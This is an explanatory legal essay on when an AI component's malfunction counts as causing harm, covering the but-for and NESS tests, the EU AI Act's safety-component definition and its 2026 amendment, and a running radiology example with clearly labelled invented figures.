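# When an AI component's malfunction counts as causing harm

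## What is being decided, and the terms it needs

Safety law and liability law both depend on judgements about what causes what, and these judgements increasingly concern AI components. An AI component is an AI system that works as one part of a product, a larger AI system, or a procedure that people carry out. When it malfunctions, it gives a wrong output or none, and usually an injury follows only if something else also goes wrong. Tort law, the branch of private law that deals with compensation for injuries, has two tests that might settle such cases. Under the but-for test, something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of AI agents, gives a short form of the second test, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

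An AI tool reads a patient's chest scan, which shows a lung tumour, and reports the scan as normal. A radiologist then reads the same scan, with the tool's result on the screen, and also misses the tumour. By the time anyone finds it, it is too late to treat. Either reader could have caught it, and if the tool had flagged it, the radiologist would have ordered more tests. Did the tool's miss cause the harm? The maker can point out that the radiologist had the same image and the final word. The radiologist can reply that a tool with a good record had just reported a normal scan. A more general question, mainly for regulators, is whether the tool is a safety-relevant component that the law should treat as such before any hospital buys it.

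The tool's miss is a malfunction, though not obviously one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as a function not performing as intended, or as a system falling short of the performance its provider has stated. A tool sold as finding 95% of cancers meets its stated performance when it misses one in twenty. Each miss is still a failure to do what the tool is for, and the guidance lists misclassifications among its examples. Causal questions need this wider sense because a patient is harmed by a single wrong output, not by the tool's average performance.

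### Where the law meets the question

A maker has to work out which rules apply before selling a product. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, much depends on whether a system is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now defines this, roughly, as a component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The resulting duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

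The maker may have to report an incident to a regulator. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, lists an AI tool classifying an abnormal X-ray as normal among the incidents that may need a report, in its *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software*. The European Commission's draft uses a similar example, in which a wrong image analysis leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. Under the AI Act itself, however, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

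Liability comes up when someone claims compensation. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that radiology has few precedents on how AI changes malpractice claims. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that covers AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under this directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even without a finding of fault. Such a claim doesn't depend on whether the company was careless, but it still depends on what caused the injury.

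### One past event, or a kind of component

*Attribution* is deciding whether a malfunction caused the harm in a past event. Reports and compensation claims involve attribution, and the evidence concerns a particular patient and scan, with a log of what the tool displayed and perhaps a note of what the radiologist thought. *Classification* is deciding in advance whether a kind of component is safety-relevant. Because there is no patient yet, the decision has to cover every hospital that will use the tool and every radiologist, tired or alert, who will read alongside it.

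The tort tests are for attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which surveys the law of Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States, describes the main legal use of causation as assigning responsibility to people who have harmed others. It therefore words the but-for test as a question about a past event, namely whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for what the defendant did. The European Commission's draft guidance uses much the same wording for incident reports, which suits them because a report also concerns one past event.

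The tests are harder to apply when classifying a product than when investigating an event. An investigator who asks what would have happened without the malfunction can hold the other facts fixed, because they have already occurred. A regulator who asks the same about a product not yet on sale has to assume those facts, including how often the tool will fail, who will check it and how carefully. The NESS test is even harder to apply in advance, because it refers to *actual* conditions and there are none before an event. The AI Act's definition of a safety component mentions neither test, and there seems to be no published work that applies NESS to it. Applying NESS to the definition is therefore analysis that extends tort reasoning to a purpose tort lawyers did not have in mind, and no court or regulator has to accept it.

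Whether a malfunction caused harm is a separate question from whether that kind of component is safety-relevant, and either answer can be yes when the other is no. Suppose a hospital's calendar program drops an appointment, the patient never has the scan, and the tumour grows. The dropped appointment may well have caused that harm, but one such case is weak evidence that calendar programs in general endanger patients. Or suppose the AI tool misses forty tumours in its first year and the radiologists happen to catch every one. The misses caused no harm, but a regulator might still have good reason to consider the tool safety-relevant.

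*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists a related unsolved problem, the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and backward-looking incident records.

### Factual cause and legal responsibility

Even for a single past event, "Did it cause the harm?" can mean two things. The first is whether it contributed to the outcome, which would make it a *factual cause*. The second is whether anyone is responsible for the harm, which lawyers treat partly as a question of "proximate" or "legal" cause. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, calls the first question descriptive and the second normative.

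One of the casebook's cases shows that fault is not enough to establish factual cause. Gary Garrison fell more than fourteen feet from the upper slab of a county waste station in Oregon, where the county had put up no sign warning of the drop. But Garrison and his wife knew about the drop and had talked about being careful, so the Supreme Court of Oregon held in 2002 that no reasonable juror could find that a warning would have made a difference.

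The opposite puzzle arises when the factual cause is plain but responsibility is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an English case in which a man stabbed a woman, who died because her religious convictions led her to refuse treatment. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her. Courts use the doctrines of proximate cause to decide whether the attacker legally caused her death, and theorists dispute whether those doctrines rest on policy or on some further fact about causation.

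In the tumour case, either the tool or the radiologist could have prevented the harm by catching the tumour, so the harm required both misses, and both are factual causes of it. This compares the tool with one that worked. If the comparison is instead with having no tool, whether the tool's miss was a cause depends on whether the radiologist would have seen the tumour unaided. For people in this position, the Anglo-American pattern is fairly clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two parties each had a legal duty to prevent a harm, and the harm required both their failures, each is liable. Software has no legal duties, however. Its maker may have some, but even if the tool's miss contributed to the harm, whether the maker must pay depends on rules about defects, warnings and proper use that have little to do with causation.

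Experiments with mock jurors show that judgments of a person's responsibility can change substantially even when that person's factual contribution to the harm does not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the tool had found it. When participants were told how often the tool's negative results are wrong, support for the patient in the version where both had missed the bleed fell from half to a third. The radiologist's miss made the same difference to the patient in every version, but jurors judged it more harshly in some than in others. The study did not measure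 how jurors would judge the tool's maker, since only the radiologist was on trial, but Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors. A finding that a tool was a factual cause of harm may therefore have little effect on whom a jury blames.

### A running example with invented numbers

Arguments about checks and failures go wrong easily without figures, so it helps to give the tumour case some. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

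The tool misses 5% of cancers, and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. A radiologist who relies on the tool always acts on a correct flag but misses 40% of the cancers that the tool missed. Harm follows if a radiologist working alone misses a cancer, or if the tool and a radiologist relying on it both miss it.

| Of 1,000 patients with a cancer | Radiologist alone | Radiologist relying on the tool |
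|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the cancer | no tool | 950 |
| Tool misses the cancer | no tool | 50 |
| Radiologist catches a cancer that the tool missed | no tool | 30 |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 20 |

With the tool, 20 patients suffer harm instead of 100, but the tool malfunctioned in all 20 of those cases. Much of the disagreement about how to judge such components comes from considering only one of these facts.

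The 40% could be high because the radiologist defers to the tool, or because the cancers the tool misses are faint or oddly placed and most people would miss them too. The 10% can't separate these explanations because it is an average over all cancers. If a radiologist working alone would also miss 10% of the 50 cancers the tool misses, that makes 5 patients, and reliance on the tool accounts for the other 15. If the radiologist would miss 40% of them unaided, reliance accounts for none.

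Real experiments have found both effects. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, first without AI and then with fake AI results. On four cancers that the fake AI labelled normal, the radiologists' misses rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Because the images and readers were the same each time, the difficulty of the cancers cannot explain the rise. The study was a small pilot with five radiologists in the analysis, and its margins of error are wide. The interval around the highest figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, which includes the invented 40%. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment on cancers that a computer aid had missed. Readers with the aid recognised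 21% of them, and a separate group without it recognised only 46%, so those cancers were hard for people too.

Some studies have found larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the system was simulated and gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then wrong ones for 12 of 40 images.

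*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* seems to point the other way. When the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader had been an AI as if it had been a human. But that study compares AI with a human colleague, while the chest X-ray pilot and the older mammography experiment compare AI with no help, and Dratsch and colleagues compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. Radiologists could defer to a wrong AI and defer even more to a wrong colleague. The invented 40% is best taken as a plausible figure for a radiologist who relies on the tool fairly heavily.

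### Hazard and harm

Of the 50 cancers that the tool misses, 20 lead to harm and 30 do not, because the radiologist catches them. The usual terms for this difference come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI regulators borrow. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and an AI *hazard* as one that could plausibly do so. The 30 misses that the radiologist catches are hazards, because each was a malfunction that could plausibly have injured someone.

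Whether anyone records those 30 misses depends on which definition of an incident they use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act's "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred, not near misses, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts them. A regulator who relied only on serious-incident reports would learn of at most 20 of the tool's 50 misses.

This matters a good deal for classification, because the AI Act's definition of a safety component refers to failures that *endanger* people, and a person can be in danger without coming to harm. It is less clear how many people the tool endangers, because that depends on whether the radiologist's check is part of what is being assessed. If the tool is assessed alone, one could say it endangered 50 people, of whom the radiologist rescued 30. One could also assess the tool and the radiologist as a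 single procedure, which endangered only the 20 patients whom both failed.

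## The European Union's test for a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift truck with an AI system that detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. That system has a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The failure route covers systems with other purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of a lift's doors. Its maker may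 have wanted only to make the lift efficient, but people can get hurt if the system malfunctions.

The first route depends on the component's purpose, which is whatever its provider (usually the maker) has stated in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. The second depends on what happens when the component fails, so an assessor has to study how it works and how it can break down. The European Commission therefore rates the provider's control as high on the first route and lower on the second. If only the stated purpose counted, a maker could keep an emergency brake outside the definition by selling it as a comfort feature.

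The definition covers components of a product or of another AI system. A procedure that people carry out is neither, so a tool that reads scans before a radiologist does is not a component of their joint routine under the Act. It may not need to be a component of anything, because the Commission's draft treats an AI system as a product itself if its maker sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose and EU product law regulates it directly. A tumour-detection tool sold on its own would normally fit that description, as a medical device. If a manufacturer instead builds the same software into a scanner, the software is a component, and someone has to decide whether it is a safety component.

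Whether finding tumours is a safety function is debatable. Its purpose is to reduce a risk to health, which fits the wording of the definition. But the function has to be a safety function "for that product", and the scanner did not create the tumour. The Commission's examples mostly concern dangers from the equipment itself, such as a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area, or a system that shuts equipment down when gas builds up. If safety functions cover only dangers of that kind, the tool's status as a safety component depends entirely on what happens when it fails.

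### What follows from qualifying

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, a safety component is high-risk only if its product meets two conditions. The product must fall under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, which cover lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances and much else. It must also have to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. The same conditions apply to an AI system that is itself a product. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, run a risk management system, use training data that meet quality criteria and test the system against thresholds fixed in advance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the duties in full.

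Because of the second condition, a component can be dangerous when it fails and still not be high-risk, if the law treats the surrounding product as simple enough for its maker to assess alone. The condition is less clear when a law, such as the one on toys, lets a manufacturer assess its own product as long as it follows published standards that cover all the safety requirements. The European Commission would still count such a product as meeting the condition, reasoning that a manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot decide how the Act classifies an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), calls this reading broad and thinks it catches more systems than businesses may have assumed.

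The manufacturer can still choose how the product is assessed. According to recital 20 of the July 2026 amendment, printed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a high-risk component does not automatically mean that an outside body must assess the whole product. A product can therefore contain a high-risk AI system that no outside body has examined.

For some products the label has less direct effect. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. In July 2026 the legislature moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The forklift's braking system can therefore be a high-risk safety component even though its maker's detailed duties come from machinery law, and some of those duties have not been written yet.

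The high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products and from 2 December 2027 to the separate list of uses in Annex III. That list includes safety components of critical infrastructure and has its own exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, links the postponement of these dates partly to late technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

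### The July 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Article 3(14), which previously left "safety function" undefined, now ties it to the component's intended purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for the "non-safety related aspects" of things like convenience, automation, quality control, user assistance and better performance. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

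The two new paragraphs seem to change little as far as danger to people is concerned. An AI system that picks songs for a toy has no safety function and hurts nobody when it fails, so it was never a safety component. A lift-door system whose failure can injure someone was one before the amendment and still is. The exclusion may give makers of harmless systems clearer wording to rely on, but because of the override they still have to consider what happens if the system fails.

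Danger to property is treated differently from danger to people, because Article 3(14) mentions property and Article 6(1b) does not. In a hypothetical case, an AI system saves fuel in the boiler of an unstaffed pumping station. If the system fails, the boiler could explode and destroy the building, but nobody is ever near it. The system qualifies as a safety component under the failure route in Article 3(14). If saving fuel is a non-safety aspect of performance, Article 6(1a) then excludes the system, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion because no person is in danger.

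One could resist that result by arguing that a system able to blow up a building is not used *solely* for non-safety aspects, so the exclusion never applies. One could also argue that "safety" in Article 6(1b) includes the safety of property, since Article 3(14) uses the word that way. The legislature's explanation, in recital 7 of the amendment, still refers to adverse effects on persons *or property*, which suggests that the omission was an oversight. But the words "or property" are missing, and a maker whose system endangers only property has a reasonable argument that the system is exempt.

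Recital 7 also differs from the article it explains. In Article 6(1a), the words "non-safety related aspects" apply to the whole list, so user assistance that protects people is not excluded. In the recital, similar words apply only to quality control, and a system whose sole function is user assistance is treated as having no safety function. The maker of a driver-assistance system could therefore argue that it has no safety function because it only assists the user. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so the article should prevail. Even if the maker won that argument, the system would still qualify as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

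### How the Commission reads the failure route

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the amendment. They quote the old wording of Article 3(14) but already explain a safety function by its intended purpose, as the new wording does. In the part on general principles, the Commission accepts that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

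The final guidelines are late, as the Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, does not list the final text among its developments, and none seems to have been published as of early December 2026. The passages on dangerous failure may therefore still change, and the Commission will at least have to account for Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b).

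In the draft, the European Commission explains endangerment as putting a person or property at risk, and then as "an increase in hazard". It says an AI system may do this by causing a product to enter or stay in an unsafe state, preventing a protective response, or enabling a dangerous operation that the law tries to prevent. Purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not count, but serious psychological harm does.

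These explanations cover failures to act as well as harmful actions. If the scanner's software reports a normal chest and the radiologist therefore orders no further tests, the software has arguably prevented a protective response. The explanations also combine two ideas that safety engineers usually keep apart. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a gas leak, while risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which is also how the Act defines it. An "increase in hazard" could mean either that a new source of harm has appeared or that harm has become more likely.

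The Commission also requires that the likelihood of failure be more than a "theoretical possibility" and lead to danger "in the product context". This wording is hard to parse because it combines the chance that the component fails with the chance that its failure puts someone in danger. If the test were how likely the component is to fail, a very reliable component could fall outside the definition even if its failure would be deadly, and manufacturers work hardest on the reliability of just such components. It makes more sense to assume the component fails and ask whether a realistic danger follows in that particular product.

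The Commission's examples fit this second reading fairly well.

| AI system | Its purpose | What its failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this |
| Heating scheduler that learns household habits | Saving energy | Discomfort, higher bills | No |
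| Smart thermostat | Comfort, saving energy | Usually discomfort or higher bills | No, unless its failure goes beyond these |
| Lift-door control | Efficient lift operation | Injury to passengers | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Unexpected steering into a collision | Yes |
| Targeting system for crop spraying | Using less chemical | Spraying people nearby | Yes |
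| Music recommender in a toy | Entertainment | Nothing dangerous | No |

The first two systems have the same purpose and differ only in what happens when they malfunction. For the gas appliance, the effect of a malfunction depends partly on the rest of the product. If a separate valve reliably shut off the gas whenever combustion went wrong, a maker could argue that the optimiser's failure would not lead to fire or carbon monoxide. The Commission does not discuss how reliable such a valve would have to be.

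Thermostats are harder to classify than the table suggests. In most homes, a failed thermostat means a chilly evening, but during a cold spell it could cause hypothermia in a frail tenant. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that thermostats, smart door locks and child locks may be safety components, depending on their design and foreseeable conditions of use, especially where children or vulnerable people are involved. Since every thermostat maker can foresee that some customers will be frail, it is unclear how many thermostats the general "no" applies to.

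Lane assistance qualifies because it might steer the car into something. The Commission does not say whether it would also qualify if it could only fail to notice the car drifting, and the example leaves out the driver, who might correct either mistake. All the systems that qualify by the failure route in these examples control a physical process rather than only informing a person. The general explanation covers systems that "control or influence" hazardous processes, which could include a tool that influences a radiologist, but a maker of such a tool has no close example to follow.

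### Endangers, could endanger, would endanger

Article 3(14) covers a component whose failure "endangers" people, while Article 6(1b) covers a system whose failure "would endanger" them. The Commission mostly writes "could endanger" in its draft and its shorter web summary, though one passage of the draft uses "would". In ordinary English these are different thresholds. All three phrases fit the combustion optimiser in a badly protected gas appliance, so the difference hardly matters there. It matters a good deal for the thermostat, whose failure *could* endanger the frail tenant. It is much less natural to say that its failure *would* endanger people, because it rarely does.

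In the invented tumour figures, a patient whose cancer the tool misses has a 40% chance of going untreated, and is in danger on any sensible view. A maker might disagree because the radiologist catches most of the misses, but only by taking "would endanger" to mean "would injure". If the radiologist caught all but one in a thousand of the missed cancers, a miss still could endanger a patient, but whether it would is open to argument. The Act defines risk by probability and severity but sets no figure for either. The choice between "could" and "would" therefore matters most for components whose failures are usually harmless, either because something else catches them or because they are dangerous only in unusual conditions.

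All three versions also leave out the causal test. "Endangers" could mean that the failure is enough by itself to put someone in danger, or that the danger would not exist without the failure, which is the but-for wording the Commission uses in its separate draft on incident reports. It could also mean only that the failure makes harm more likely. The scanner's software easily meets this third meaning, but it does not meet the first if a competent radiologist reads every scan, because the radiologist would also have to miss what the software missed before anyone was hurt.

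The Commission's draft on classification points towards the third. It covers systems that may "create or amplify risks", and something can amplify a risk without being enough to cause the harm on its own. The phrase "an increase in hazard" points the same way, but an increase has to be measured against something. Compared with a tool that works, each missed cancer raises the patient's chance of harm from zero to 40% in the invented figures. Compared with no tool, this one lowers the risk for patients as a whole. Both comparisons are correct, and the Commission does not say which one it means.

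Other parts of the Act give some evidence of how close the connection has to be. Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that *directly* protect the infrastructure or people, and whose failure might *directly* lead to risks to the infrastructure. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", but Article 3(14) includes neither that phrase nor the word "directly".

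The better argument seems to be that the failure route is not limited to direct dangers, because the legislature used "directly" in recital 55, which is about critical infrastructure, and left it out of the general definition. A maker could argue from the recital that the limit applies generally, and that a danger which passes through a radiologist's judgement is indirect. The Commission comes close to this once, when it says that optimising performance is not a safety function where failure would not "directly" lead to risks, but that remark explains the safety-function route. Even for critical infrastructure, the Commission does not always use the word. Its public overview, *AI Act*, describes safety components there as ones whose failure "could put the life and health of citizens at risk".

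### Whether an ordinary error is a malfunction

The failure route also depends on what counts as a failure or malfunction. A maker could argue that a single miss is not a malfunction when the tool's overall accuracy is as good as promised.

The Act gives this view some support. Article 3(18) defines an AI system's performance as its *ability* to achieve its intended purpose, and a single miss does not show that a system lacks that ability. The Commission's draft on incident reports mentions falling short of stated performance, which can also be read this way. On this narrow view, the tool malfunctions when it crashes, when a software update makes it worse, or when its accuracy drops to 80% on scans from a new machine.

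The European Commission's classification draft points to a wider view. It lists incorrect outputs, "such as false negatives or false positives", among the things that failure or malfunctioning may include, alongside loss of function, drift, delays and misclassification that leads to hazardous control decisions. A missed tumour is a false negative, and the draft contains no exception for errors within a stated rate. The cause can be a software fault or an outside influence, such as an unforeseen data format. The definition covers "failure *or* malfunctioning", so someone reluctant to call a missed tumour a malfunction could still accept that the tool failed to find it.

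The narrow view also makes the number of malfunctions depend on what the maker promised. Suppose two identical tools each miss 10% of cancers, and one maker advertises 95% accuracy and the other 85%. Only the first tool falls short of its stated performance, though both are equally bad for patients. A maker could reduce its malfunctions by promising less. The maker's promise is therefore a poor test of whether a component is dangerous, though it may be an acceptable test in a contract dispute, where the promise is what the buyer paid for.

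Visible breakdowns are often less dangerous than wrong results. If the tool shows a blank screen, the radiologist knows there is no result and reads the scan alone, but a false all-clear can mislead them. A test that ignored ordinary false negatives would leave out much of what makes the tool dangerous.

The two views will often lead to the same classification, however. A tool that misses 5% of cancers when working normally can degrade until it misses 15%, which is a malfunction on any view. The extra misses would be the same kind of false all-clear as the usual ones, so if false all-clears endanger patients, the tool is a safety component on either view. The disagreement matters more for attribution, which depends on whether a particular patient's missed tumour was a malfunction. Even there, it matters less for serious-incident reports, because Article 3(49) covers "an incident or malfunctioning",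 so a provider who denies that there was a malfunction may still have an incident to report.

### How broad the definition should be

According to recital 7, the legislature amended the definition because providers could not tell whether their systems qualified, and because the high-risk category risked covering more systems than the dangers justified. These concerns have some merit. If every AI feature in a toy or kitchen appliance triggered the full set of high-risk duties, makers would spend money documenting song recommendations, and regulators would have less time for lifts and brakes. Recital 7 covers dangerous failures in much less detail. Its account of the safety function begins with "First", but no second point follows.

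Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, worry about the opposite mistake. They warn that any further narrowing of the definition could push systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. In their forklift example, the system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, the brake never engages, and there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy such systems rather than fall on the driver.

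The current wording does not have the effect on braking systems that Ståhl and Romani fear. A system whose stated purpose is to prevent collisions has a safety function, and its failure endangers people, so it qualifies as a safety component on either ground. Their complaint about machinery is stronger. Makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards until the new machinery rules arrive, but, as they point out, standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

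Because the safety function is now narrower, the failure route has to cover every dangerous system whose maker describes it as a convenience. The vagueness of "endangers" therefore matters more, and the maker is usually the first to decide what the word means. Under Article 6(4), a provider who concludes that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk has to document that assessment before selling the system. Article 6 contains no matching duty for a provider who concludes that a component of a lift or a scanner endangers nobody.

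## The but-for test and the choice of comparison

To apply the but-for test, an investigator imagines the past without one event and works out whether the harm would still have occurred. For example, a lift's AI door control might fail, causing the doors to close on a passenger's arm. If the doors would have stayed open had the control worked, the failure is a but-for cause of the injury. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence.

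Courts have good reasons to start with the but-for test. It needs only one comparison, and it screens out faults that made no difference, such as the missing sign at the Oregon waste station. Compensation is usually meant to put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong, so a court has to make much the same comparison to decide how much to award. The test's best-known weakness is overdetermined harm, where removing one of two sufficient causes may change nothing.

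### What takes the place of the event

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) states the test using a causal model, which makes it easier to see what the everyday wording leaves open. A causal model is a set of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Some values, called background conditions, are set outside the model. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one changes its value, keeps the background conditions and the equations for the other variables, and recalculates.

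The tumour case needs three variables: the tool's output, whether the radiologist orders more tests, and whether the patient comes to harm. The output can be a flag, an all-clear, or nothing if the hospital has no tool. After a flag, the radiologist orders tests. After an all-clear, they order tests only if they would spot the tumour despite the all-clear. With no tool, they order tests only if they would spot it unaided. Whether they would spot the tumour on this scan in each of those two situations is a background condition. The patient comes to harm if the radiologist orders no tests.

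Suppose a patient is harmed after an AI component wrongly gives the all-clear. If the component had flagged the tumour, the radiologist would have ordered tests and the patient would not have been harmed. Whether the harm would still have occurred if the component had given no output depends on whether the radiologist would have spotted the tumour unaided. Applying the but-for test therefore requires specifying what, if anything, would have replaced the false all-clear.

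Beckers and colleagues build the choice of comparison into their definition, which covers statements such as "the all-clear, rather than a flag, caused the harm, rather than a timely diagnosis". Their full definition also lets an investigator hold some other facts fixed at their actual values while changing the event. If the investigator holds none fixed, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

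### The Commission's draft on serious incidents

The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents uses a but-for test. An incident or malfunction counts as causal if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred. The draft doesn't require certainty, but it is unclear about how much probability is enough. It joins "reasonably likely" and "more probable" with "respectively". "More probable" presumably means above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could mean less. The drafter may have been thinking of the German *beziehungsweise*, which can mean "or rather". If so, the stricter phrase is meant to correct the looser one.

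Causation can be indirect, and the Commission gives four examples:

- An AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, which leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor fails to detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
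- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that remain.

In all four, someone else acts between the system's error and the harm, and the Commission still treats the error as a cause. This follows from the but-for test, because a decision in the middle of the chain does not break the dependence as long as a correct output would have changed that decision. (The draft separately excludes some errors by users.)

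The examples mostly assume the counterfactual without showing how to establish it. A maker would dispute the very claim that the wrong image analysis "led" the physician to the wrong diagnosis. The low-risk example comes closest to stating a comparison, but "otherwise" could mean with a correct classification or with none. In the loan example, the lender might have rejected the application anyway because of the applicant's other debts.

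In the recruitment example, the result of the but-for test depends on which harm is considered. A discarded candidate might not have got the job anyway, so the malfunction may fail the test as a cause of the lost job. But the relevant harm under the AI Act is the infringement of the candidate's rights, which was complete when the system discarded the application.

A report also requires more than a causal link. The Commission wants infringements of fundamental rights reported only when they significantly affect those rights on a large scale, so one wrongly refused loan would not qualify. If the two medical systems are medical devices, injuries to their patients fall under medical-device reporting instead.

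The Commission does not explain "in its concrete form", but the phrase obviously allows a malfunction to be a but-for cause of a death at a particular time, even though the person would have died eventually. If a patient whose tumour the tool missed dies in March but would otherwise have lived another two years, the death in its concrete form would not have occurred without the malfunction, so the maker can't deny causation by pointing out that the cancer was incurable. The same applies to an injury that would have happened anyway but in a milder form.

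If the harm is described in this much detail, almost anything that affects an outcome counts as a cause, because it changes some detail of the harm. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software crashes and delays an operation from Tuesday to Thursday, and the patient dies during surgery, as they would have on Tuesday. The Thursday death would not have occurred without the crash, yet the crash gave the patient two more days. It makes more sense to count only differences that left the patient worse off, such as an earlier death or a more serious injury. But the test is then no longer purely about causes, because it requires judging how well off the patient would have been without the crash.

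The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents banks and other financial firms. Its *Consultation Response* (2025) calls the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing without quantitative criteria, and asks for clarification.

The complaint is partly fair. "More probable" is a rough quantitative criterion, but "reasonably likely" is not, and indirect causation makes the vagueness worse. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a correct output would have changed the doctor's diagnosis, and a 70% chance that a correct diagnosis would then have saved the patient. The chance of both is only 49%. A provider would report the incident if it checked each link separately, but might not if it checked the whole chain. The final guidance could fix this part of the problem by stating that the threshold applies to the whole chain.

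A fixed number probably matters less for reports than for compensation. Reports are partly meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, and an authority that hears only of cases above 50% could miss a pattern made up of many doubtful cases. AFME did not propose a figure.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found no final version after the July 2026 amendment, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting rules. The delay in the final guidance matters less now because those rules cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment has postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk.

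### A working tool or no tool

The Commission's draft compares what happened with what would have happened without the malfunction. In its summary of the draft, *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper instead gives the test as "but for the AI system, the harm would not have occurred". DLA Piper also limits the test to direct causation, a restriction that the draft does not contain.

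DLA Piper's wording replaces "malfunction" with "AI system", which changes the baseline. Removing the malfunction leaves a working tool, which would have flagged the tumour, whereas removing the AI system leaves a radiologist alone with the scan. Under DLA Piper's wording, the maker therefore has a defence whenever the radiologist would have missed the tumour unaided, a fact that is irrelevant under the Commission's wording.

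DLA Piper's wording can also cover more than the Commission's. Suppose the tool works as intended and flags a shadow that should be biopsied. The shadow turns out to be harmless, but the biopsy punctures the patient's lung. There is no malfunction to remove, but without the AI system there might have been no biopsy.

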